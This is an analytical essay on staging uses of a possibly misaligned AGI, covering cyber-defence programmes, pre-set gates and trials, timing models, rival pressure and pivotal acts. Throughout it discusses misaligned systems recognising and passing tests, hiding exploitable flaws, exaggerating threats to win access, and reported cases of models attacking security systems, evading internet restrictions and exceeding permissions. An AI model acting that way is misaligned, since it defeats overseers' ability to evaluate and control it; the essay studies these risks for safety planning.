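On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model for defensive security work. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and other large technology companies, two security firms, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

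Project Glasswing was urgent because other developers would soon have similar models, and some might release them less carefully. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared more large AI-driven cyberattacks that year. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft that predicted a wave of models able to exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The project follows Bostrom's principle fairly closely, since it tries to put a capability to defensive use before it is used offensively. It also resembles the defensive work that Karnofsky proposed for Magma in 2022. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence.

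Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports the main result so far, which is that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is good evidence that the model can find serious flaws, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the figure, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how much safer the software has become. If one team could repair 50 flaws a week and test the repairs, 10,000 flaws would take it nearly four years. The benefit also depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Attackers whose models work in much the same way probably would have found many of them, and repairing those removes a real danger.

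In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements. Wider access protects more software but creates more opportunities for theft or misuse. If each organisation had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200.

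OpenAI set different limits on access to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. It plans to expand access and relax some of these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI also claims that Astra leads the field in cybersecurity, but that claim is about the model's skill, not how many flaws anyone has repaired with it.

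Restricting access works only if Anthropic chooses trustworthy partners and they protect their access. OpenAI released its model publicly, which is safe only if people can't get around the model's refusals. Both approaches mainly address misuse by people rather than misalignment in the model itself. If Mythos Preview had been misaligned, Project Glasswing would have put it to work first on some of the world's most important software.

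### Should a possibly unaligned system do defensive work late?

The main objection to using the company's AGI for defence is that, if the system is misaligned, the company would be training and equipping an attacker. To find flaws in a power grid, the system needs hacking skills and detailed knowledge of the grid. To protect people from pathogens, it may need information on how pathogens could become more dangerous. Defensive work also achieves little unless its results reach the outside world, whereas a proof can stay on an isolated computer. The company should therefore start with the safer uses described earlier.

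One reply is that a superintelligent system probably has much of this knowledge already, or can work it out, so withholding a textbook on computer security would achieve little. But the details of a particular hospital's network are harder to infer, and working on that network would also give the system access to it. The reply therefore supports early work on public, open-source code much better than early work inside a hospital or a working power station.

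It also helps to divide each field into smaller uses. Most of the danger comes from a few of them, and the company can postpone those without postponing the whole field:

| Field | Could come fairly early | Should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Patches for open-source code, with proofs of what they change | Searching and repairing live power grids |
| Biology | A narrow program that adds outbreak alarms | Vaccine design and laboratory work |
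| Forecasting | Percentages in answer to questions that staff write | Broad advice to governments |
| Agreements | Short programs that all parties can read | Acting as mediator or inspector |

Defensive work might also make the AGI less dangerous. A well-defended power grid is harder for any attacker to disable, including the company's own AGI. This benefit is smallest if the AGI is misaligned, which is when the company most needs it, because the AGI would try to leave open flaws that it could use later. Repairs are more likely to protect against the AGI if a different AI has checked them.

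The remaining disagreement is mostly about the background hazard. If it is 0.01 points a month, eliminating it for a year would reduce total risk by 0.12 points, which wouldn't justify the 1.5 points of risk that the earlier example assumed for early access to power grids. If careless rivals are about to deploy dangerous systems and the hazard is 1 point a month, lowering it by a tenth for a year would reduce total risk by 1.2 points, and the case for accepting some risk is much stronger. People who expect such a race will want defensive work early, while those who think there is time will want the AGI to spend it on proofs, reviewer programs and measurable research.

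The company needs independent evidence of how close its rivals are, because a misaligned AGI that wanted access to the outside world would have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Direct contact with rivals may provide some of this evidence more safely than the AGI could.

### Better alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making an AGI more reliably aligned also creates a danger. An AGI that does what its users want can help them take over a country, or worse, while people can't reliably use a misaligned AGI to carry out their plans because it pursues something else. If one group has the only aligned system, that group may gain more power than any existing technology provides. If many groups have one, any of them could misuse it.

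Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument depends on their narrow definition of alignment, under which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want. A system that followed its users only within firm limits would be less useful to a dictator. They accept that some methods could reduce misalignment without increasing misuse, so the trade-off isn't logically necessary. But they argue that many current alignment methods, and likely improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

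A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would change the company's plans. Suppose, as before, that the system has a 50% chance of being misaligned and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, and that there is a 5% chance that people would use an aligned system to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 22.5%, with 20 points from misalignment and 2.5 from misuse. If research lowers the chance of misalignment to 10%, the total risk falls to 8.5%, and misuse now contributes 4.5 points, more than half.

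If people would misuse an aligned system half the time, the same research would raise total risk from 45 points to 49. In this simple model, alignment research lowers total risk only if an aligned system in human hands is less dangerous than a misaligned one. Most people who work on the problem would probably agree that it is, but that depends on who controls the aligned system and who can stop them.

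The comparison would also change if misaligned systems were less likely to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's objection that extreme power doesn't generally serve a system's goals better than a moderate amount. They reply that extreme power would be useful for goals with no limit in time or space, and that a far superior AGI might acquire it with little difficulty. They describe their case as credible rather than established. If Sharadin is right, the 40% is too high and misuse deserves a larger share of the company's attention.

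To reduce misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance. Robustness here would mean that users can't easily trick or retrain the system into dropping its limits. The company can use many of the same control methods against both a misaligned system and a malicious employee. For example, it could require two people from different departments to approve any request that involves pathogens or live computer networks.

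Governance has to cover the company's own leaders, since they would be the first people able to misuse an obedient AGI. Once they have one, others may find it hard to impose limits on them. So before its alignment research succeeds, the company should give outsiders the power to inspect and block its most dangerous requests to the AGI.

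## Deciding when to move to a more dangerous use

A good order doesn't settle when to move from one use to the next. Suppose the company's AGI has spent four months patching open-source code, and grid defence comes next. The patches work, the staff have come to like the system, and the board has a starting date in mind. All of this could sway the company if it only now decides how much evidence is enough. It should have decided before the patching began by setting a *gate*, a condition fixed in advance that the project must meet before a more dangerous use begins.

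### What a gate contains

For the move to grid defence, the company could write down the following:

- The gate opens if another developer's AI has rechecked 500 patches without finding a deliberate fault, if reviewers have caught at least 95 of 100 planted faults, and if the grid's engineers have practised cutting the system off and running the grid by hand.
- Five named people judge whether the project has met these conditions. Two of them work for the grid, and any one of the five can refuse.
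- The project goes back to patching if the AGI tries to exceed its permitted access, if reviewers catch fewer than 90 planted faults in a later round, or if the company replaces the AGI with a new version.
- Permission lapses after six months unless the judges renew it. If the project has to go back twice, the company gives up grid defence.

Deciding all this beforehand protects the company from persuading itself that a doubtful result is favourable. It also protects against the opposite mistake of repeatedly putting off the move without good reason. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries that people with a launch date could keep deciding "not today", like a swimmer who keeps balking at cold water.

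Choosing the judges is harder. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, the leading developers mostly rely on their own boards and safety committees. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI proposed that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.

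Outside judges have less to gain from a launch, but they depend on what the company lets them see. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get far less access than employees, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anyone judging whether to allow a more dangerous use has to check this. The company should therefore list in advance what the judges may inspect, and treat a condition as unmet if it withholds the evidence.

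When deciding whether to move to a more dangerous use, the company should also count failed attempts at misbehaviour. thezvi's main complaint about OpenAI's September guidelines is that they don't treat an attempt as an incident if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. A blocked attempt is nearly as informative for this decision as a successful one, because it reveals the same aims.

Going back a stage means withdrawing access and also dealing with the AGI's earlier work. If the AGI turns out to be misaligned, everything it made earlier is suspect, including the tools people used to check it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should keep track of where they have used a model's output, for example to train or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects. Under the same guidelines, a training run should stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

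### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its AGI is misaligned. The AGI then passes a trial that an aligned system would always pass and a misaligned one would pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be misaligned, and 190 of those would pass, along with all 800 aligned ones. The chance that an AGI that passes is misaligned is therefore 190 in 990, or 19.2%, so four months of faultless patches might have lowered the company's estimate by less than one percentage point.

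If a misaligned system would pass only half the time, the figure falls to 100 in 900, or 11.1%. In general, if *p* is the chance of misalignment before the trial and *q* is the chance that a misaligned system passes, the chance after a pass is

pq/(pq + 1 − p).

Suppose the estimated chance that an AGI is misaligned is 20%, and that a misaligned AGI would pass a trial 95% of the time, while an aligned one would always pass. If the trials are independent, ten passes lower the estimate to 13%. But if one in twenty misaligned systems is careless and fails every trial, while the rest are patient and pass every trial, ten passes lower the estimate only to 19.2%, the same as one pass.

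In this example, a failure would prove misalignment because an aligned system never fails. Real aligned systems can also fail by mistake. If an aligned system would fail 2% of the time and a misaligned one 5%, a failure raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 20% to only 38%, and people who want to continue will call it an accident. The company should decide before the trial which failures it will accept as accidents.

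### Trials that a misaligned system would fail

An informative trial has to offer something a misaligned system would want, and the system has to believe the opportunity is real. A chance to copy login details for a power grid while apparently unobserved offers such a system much more than patching public code under close review, which offers very little.

OpenAI built a trial of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation involved in that incident and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the trial can detect this kind of cheating, so Astra's result is evidence of improvement.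 It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had also worked on making Astra respect security restrictions, and a model might recognise a test that resembles a well-known incident.

A good trial can be nearly worthless if the system is likely to recognise it as a trial. Suppose a misaligned system behaves well in every trial it recognises and fails half of those it mistakes for real use. If it recognises four in five, it passes 90% of all trials, and one pass lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned from 20% to only 18.4%. If it recognises one in five, it passes 60%, and one pass lowers the estimate to 13%.

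OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that would block a run, according to The Indian Express. Developers can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this count is a lower limit because a model can notice a test without writing it down. Training can also make the reasoning less revealing, so the guidelines call for keeping it hidden from automated graders.

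Developers can make tests harder to recognise by copying real tasks and mixing them into ordinary work. They can also learn from limited real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that employees saw while using a model trained for long tasks, and that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. A gate should work much like this when a project has to go back a stage.

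However, even limited real use carries some risk, which the company has to accept to learn from it. For grid defence, the company could start the AGI on a copy of one substation's software, then move it to one working substation that engineers can run by hand. Each increase in access needs a separate decision on whether to proceed.

### How long to wait

Good trials and work to make the next use safer both take time, and the background hazard adds risk every month. The company should delay the next use as long as each month of delay reduces that use's risk by more than the background hazard adds.

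Suppose the next use has a 10% risk of its own, safety work cuts that risk by 8% of its current value each month, and the background hazard is 0.5 percentage points a month. In the first month, waiting removes 0.8 points of risk and adds 0.5. Waiting stops reducing total risk when the use's own risk reaches 6.25%, because 8% of 6.25 is 0.5. That takes a little under six months.

| Months of waiting | Own risk at the start of the use | Background risk while waiting | Total |
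|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 |

Total risk hardly changes between three and nine months, so the company should worry less about the exact date than about whether the 8% figure is accurate. Own risk falls only when people build checks, repair faults and run trials, so if they stop, there is no reason to keep waiting.

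*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines the same trade-off. In that model, the best time to deploy is when safety improves at the same proportional rate as the background hazard accumulates. If the company multiplies the chances of avoiding each catastrophe instead of adding the risks in percentage points, the threshold in the example falls from 6.25% to about 5.9%.

The calculation assumes that the next use would end the background hazard, but most uses wouldn't. If grid defence removes only 0.2 of the 0.5 points, the other 0.3 continue whether or not the company waits. A month's delay then adds 0.2 points of background risk, so waiting lowers total risk until grid defence's own risk falls to 2.5%, after almost 17 months. Advising the board removes none of the hazard, so there is no safety reason to start it while its own risk is still falling.

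The same comparison shows how long a delay a trial can justify. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time in the next use. The use then carries an 8% risk of catastrophe. A trial that catches half of misaligned systems cuts this to 4% if the company cancels the use after a failed trial. If each month of delay adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, that trial justifies a delay of up to eight months. A trial that catches 5% of misaligned systems cuts the risk by only 0.4 points, which doesn't justify even one month.

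Slow safety progress can make starting now less risky than starting later. If the use's own risk fell by only 4% of itself each month, waiting would never lower the total risk in this example, because the first month would remove 0.4 points and add 0.5, and later months would remove even less. But the company can also cancel the use, which is often the better choice when nobody knows how to make it safer.

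### Bostrom's case for short waits

Bostrom's paper is about one large step, the launch of superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and in his models a short delay is usually best. The main difference from the company's calculation is that Bostrom adds up the expected years of life of people alive today, whereas the company wants the lowest chance of a catastrophe for humanity.

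In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. Superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching at once is then better than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

When waiting makes the launch safer, his formula puts the best moment at the point where the risk has fallen to

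(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* is the yearly rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls 8% a month, *r* is about 1, so the threshold is 2.4%. If the risk starts at 10%, the wait is about 17 months.

This is longer than the six months in the company's example only because the example assumed such a high background hazard. The next table keeps the company's 10% and 8% but varies the harm from waiting. Bostrom's row uses his formula, and the other rows use the simpler rule.

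| What a month of waiting costs | Points a month | Own risk at which waiting stops paying | Months of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's dangers other than AI, spread over the century | 0.01 | 0.1% | 53 |
| The same dangers within ten years | 0.07 | 0.9% | 29 |
| Ordinary deaths, as in Bostrom's model | 0.21 | 2.4% | 17 |
| The company's example | 0.5 | 6.25% | 6 |
| An imminent launch by careless rivals | 1 | 12.5% | 0 |

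Most of Bostrom's urgency therefore comes from ageing and disease. Someone who counts only disasters for all of humanity would wait much longer at the same rate of safety progress, unless rivals raised the hazard. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

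His more detailed models are closer to the company's situation. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use its help, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause makes sense for the company, which already has its system, but the advice to hurry beforehand depends much more on how heavily people weigh deaths from ageing.

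Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which the chance of catastrophe may be anything from 1% to 99% and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then works like a gate, because researchers launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of launching on a fixed date. But these tests assume that a more dangerous system fails more often, and a patient misaligned system would pass them all, however dangerous it was.

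Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers questioned why the paper centres on a person's own remaining years when people also care about their children and about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours later dates and concern for parents favours earlier ones, and that he wouldn't defend the focus on one's own years as the correct standpoint overall. Another reader objected that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely a medical breakthrough against ageing is, though he accepts that one could justify waiting as long as 50 years.

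### Rivals and haste

Karnofsky's inaction risk is the chance that a less careful developer causes the disaster instead. It is a reason to hurry only to the extent that going first would prevent that disaster, so it can't simply be added to the background hazard.

Suppose the company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it took the step now, and that this risk falls by 8% a month, or 0.8 points in the first month. A rival has a 5% chance each month of taking the same step, and its system would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time. Suppose also that whoever takes the step safely first can protect everyone from the other's system, and that other dangers add 0.1 points of risk a month. If the company waits a month, it has a 5% chance of facing the rival's 30% risk instead of its own 10%, which adds 1 point on average. With the other dangers, waiting adds 1.1 points and removes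 0.8, so the company should go ahead.

If the rival were exactly as careful as the company, it would make no difference which of them went first. Only the other dangers would count, and the company should wait about 25 months, until its own risk is down to 1.25%. The total risk would be about 3.7 points, compared with 10 for going ahead at once.

Now suppose both developers are equally careful, but each estimates its own risk at 10% and the other's at 30%. Both go ahead immediately, so the world faces at least 10 percentage points of risk instead of 3.7. Karnofsky conceded that developers easily persuade themselves that their own system is safer, so this mistake is probably common.

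When one developer brings its launch forward, it also gives the other a reason to hurry. The other may raise its estimate of the chance of a launch in any given month from 5% to 15%. The risk from waiting then rises from 1.1 points to 3.1, although neither system has become more dangerous. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, since such an actor could use them to launch sooner.

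For most of the company's ten tasks, rivals are no reason to hurry, because proving a conjecture or running a laboratory a month earlier doesn't stop anyone else from launching a dangerous system.

A developer with a lead has an easier choice, because it can use some of the lead to pause and take precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A three-month lead would let the developer cut its own risk from 10% to 7.8%, or further if safety work goes fastest at the start. But Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months long.

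### Pauses and policies in 2026

AI developers' safety policies already contain something like gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions under which developers would halt development and deployment if their safeguards were insufficient. Competition has since led at least one developer to weaken such a promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the new version in force since 24 February. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

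This follows the logic of spending a lead, but it makes the decision to proceed depend on something other than how dangerous the system is. A developer's own system is just as risky when the developer has no lead as when it has a long one. A developer with no lead is right to continue only if its rivals are more dangerous and going ahead would protect people from them, and it is a poor judge of both.

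In August, by contrast, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. The framework was a real gate in one important respect, because OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand and treated uncertainty as a reason to slow down.

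The pauses that followed had less definite conditions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume, and moved safety research to the new systems first. It held its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI worked out many of the new requirements during the pause, under pressure to resume, which is better than having no requirements but is what a gate is meant to avoid.

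OpenAI's *AI policy window* mentions a stricter step for Astra, a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. *Path to Astra* called the model OpenAI's most aligned to date. Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its permissions. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base. The reversal is a good reason for a project to repeat the whole gate whenever the system changes, even if the previous version did well.

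OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September too, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. thezvi quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This requirement would apply earlier than those in most policies, before the training that might create the danger. The proposal doesn't cover deployment, and thezvi doubts that following all of it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

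By 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI had turned to resuming frontier training with stronger defences. In November, it described three stages, from research to employee use to public release, with a safety review before each move. The company's plan is similar, but its gates separate kinds of task, not just levels of access as OpenAI's stages do.

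None of these measures binds a competitor. After the shelving, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, should hold back its next large one until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. A conditional pause like this does a leader little harm and reduces the pressure on everyone behind it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic did delay initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reports that Altman said in September that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Yet OpenAI complained that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

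In response, OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability, according to a report on 1 December. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards are sufficient before its models exceed a limit. This would remove much of the penalty for waiting, because a careful developer would no longer fall behind by stopping at a limit. But OpenAI didn't say who would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify its published capability figures, which come from its own internal code.

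## Which uses come last: decisive acts, successor systems and handing over

Shared limits on capability work only if every leading developer accepts them and outsiders can verify compliance. Some writers doubt that this will happen in time, and have asked whether the first developer with an AGI should use it to end the danger from all the others. Such an act would be hard to check beforehand and hard to undo. So would having the AGI design a more capable successor, or *handing over*, which means letting AI systems make decisions that people no longer meaningfully check. These uses should come last, if the company attempts them at all, and each depends on results that the earlier uses may not deliver.

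### One act to end the danger

A *task-directed AGI* follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work that Yudkowsky largely wrote, contrasts it with a *sovereign*, an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. If people tell a task-directed AGI to paint one car pink, it should paint one car and stop. It can ask its users what they mean before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the task. Describing a safe way to do one task is also probably easier than describing everything people value. Even so, the entry describes the expected improvement as only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

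The company already gives its AGI tasks of limited scope, but that doesn't make the AGI task-directed. "Task-directed" describes what the system is trying to do, which the company doesn't know.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a *pivotal act* as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow, so that people can't call any worthwhile project pivotal by tracing a long chain of indirect benefits. Curing cancer doesn't count, and neither do the provability oracle's yes-or-no answers, because other developers would keep building AGIs as before. Copying fifty researchers' brains into computers and running the copies 10,000 times as fast does count. The copies would do about 27 years of research in a day. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer have to hurry.

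Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that somebody has to perform such an act. In his view, two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and a system that is safe because it is weak won't stop them. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He says he doesn't advocate this and means it as a slight overestimate of the power required.

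The table uses invented numbers to show why someone might prefer eliminating the background hazard to reducing it. It compares halving the hazard immediately with an act that takes two years to prepare and then eliminates the hazard.

| Background hazard per month | Risk over ten years, no change | Hazard halved at once | Hazard ended after two years | Own risk at which the act is no better than halving |
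|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 45% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If the hazard is 1% a month, even a very dangerous act is better than halving the hazard. At 0.01% a month, slightly above the rate implied by Ord's figures for dangers other than AI, the act would have to be so safe that the company would have almost no way to demonstrate it. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense only to someone who thinks the hazard is closer to the figure in the first row of the table, or higher still.

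A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues for dropping the term "pivotal act" because it divides actions too sharply into decisive and irrelevant ones and encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which is mostly not how complex systems become safer. The lower rows of the table support this argument, but in the top row, several modest improvements would have to add up to a very large reduction to compete with a decisive act.

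### MIRI's sequence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, placed the decisive act in the middle of a longer sequence. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking at each point what would most likely have led there. In chronological order, the main stages are:

1. Developers build a minimal aligned AGI and have it carry out a small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering.
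2. The resulting technology ends the acute danger from other AGI projects.
3. Humanity has a long stable period in which to work out what future it wants and how to bring it about.

The deliberation has to wait until the danger has ended because MIRI expects irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically wrong if people make them under severe time pressure.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains that the list in "Strategic Background" describes how a good outcome would most plausibly come about and was never MIRI's own plan. He also explains that "minimal" refers to the system's abilities, not to the effort spent on aligning it. Developers should work as hard as they can on safety and give the system only the abilities the task needs, since each extra one is another thing to align. A good plan should still fail safely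 if the system turns out to be much cleverer than intended.

A reader named Issa asked why there should be three stages rather than two or four. Issa had a slightly different series in mind, in which a minimal system helps build a task-directed AGI, which then helps build a sovereign. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, had complained earlier that MIRI never explained its move from one stage to two. Bensinger had also told Issa earlier that MIRI had repeatedly failed to write up its strategic thinking in a form it felt comfortable publishing. That explains why MIRI hadn't published its reasons for the number of stages, but it doesn't tell us what they were.

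The company's rule for adding a use gives a partial answer, which is that another stage is worth adding only if it removes more risk than it brings. Suppose that building a sovereign directly carries 40 points of risk. Starting with a task-directed AGI that carries 10 points and halves later risk lowers the total to 30. Putting a minimal system before that, with 4 points of its own and later risk multiplied by 0.6, lowers the total to 22. A fourth stage before these three that carried 6 points and multiplied later risk by only 0.9 would raise the total to 25.8, so three stages would be best. With other numbers, the best number of stages could be two or five.

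MIRI's sequence offers little to a company whose AGI is a black box. It requires developers to understand which problems each part of their system is working on, and to have a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them without delays of several years. It has since become more pessimistic. *The Problem* says that MIRI's research scientists think smarter-than-human AI developed this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe.

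### Could people check a decisive output?

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that no AGI output is both decisive and checkable by people. If he is right, a company that doesn't trust its AGI can't ask it for a decisive plan, check that the plan is safe, and then carry it out. He argues that if people could end the danger with what they already know, they could do it now. A decisive plan must therefore rely on something that the AGI has worked out and they haven't, so they can't use their own knowledge to foresee all the plan's results.

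The last step is hasty, because people can often check what they couldn't have found. Hardly anyone could factor 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 by hand, but anyone with patience can multiply 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 to confirm that these are its factors. Critics of Yudkowsky's claim say that checking is much easier than inventing in nearly every field of research and development.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that a decisive output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. Unlike a multiplication, a new technology has side effects to foresee, and reading its design may not reveal them. He compares this to giving people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know.

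The first step of the argument also has a gap, because people may know how to do something but lack the labour to do it. Suppose that rewriting the world's most important software, with proofs that it works, would take 5,000 experts fifty years. An AGI might do it in a few months, and a machine could check its proofs, so nobody would have to rely on an idea that people can't follow.

Barstad's feedback loop in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* uses both gaps, because people might make a lot of progress with it without accepting a single large output that they don't understand. Whether this approach can end the danger from other projects depends on several things.

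The checks have to be extremely reliable. If the route has 1,000 steps and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a serious fault, the chance that all of them are sound is only 37%. Raising that to 90% would require faults to be about ten times rarer. Machine-checked proofs may be that reliable, but human readers almost certainly won't be, and networks of small arguments would need far more accurate assessors than anyone has demonstrated.

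The steps also have to add up to the result people want. A thousand programs can each meet their specifications and still have a combined effect on companies, governments and armies that no specification describes. The AGI would influence this effect by supplying some programs readily and claiming that others are impossible.

Above all, the results have to stop other projects from building dangerous systems. Verified software can protect a hospital, but it doesn't prevent a careless developer from training a dangerous system on its own computers. To stop that developer, people must either act themselves, through laws, inspections and agreements, or carry out an AGI's plan without fully foreseeing its effects.

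Yudkowsky's claim is therefore convincing for a single dramatic act but too strong as a general rule. Many checked outputs could together put people in a much better position to end the danger by ordinary political means. He would answer that such means are too slow, but that is a forecast about governments and doesn't bear on what people can check.

### The case against planning such an act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all continue. But he denies that the first developer should therefore plan to shut down the others by force. He argues that the developer will probably have other surprising capabilities long before it has an AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger. Those outsiders can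 then help to regulate everyone.

Planning a decisive act raises the background hazard from the day a developer adopts the plan, even if the act never takes place. The developer has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with them, and as the team grows its members will start to suspect one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. The competitors will learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to build a powerful system first.

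Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down the hardware running an out-of-control AGI, preferably without harming people, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build that capability themselves. A reader replies that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but given up hope of persuading them, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help.

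In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many institutions could share the work. His example is a far more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable equipment running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install a part. In response, Yudkowsky asks who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He says he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is.

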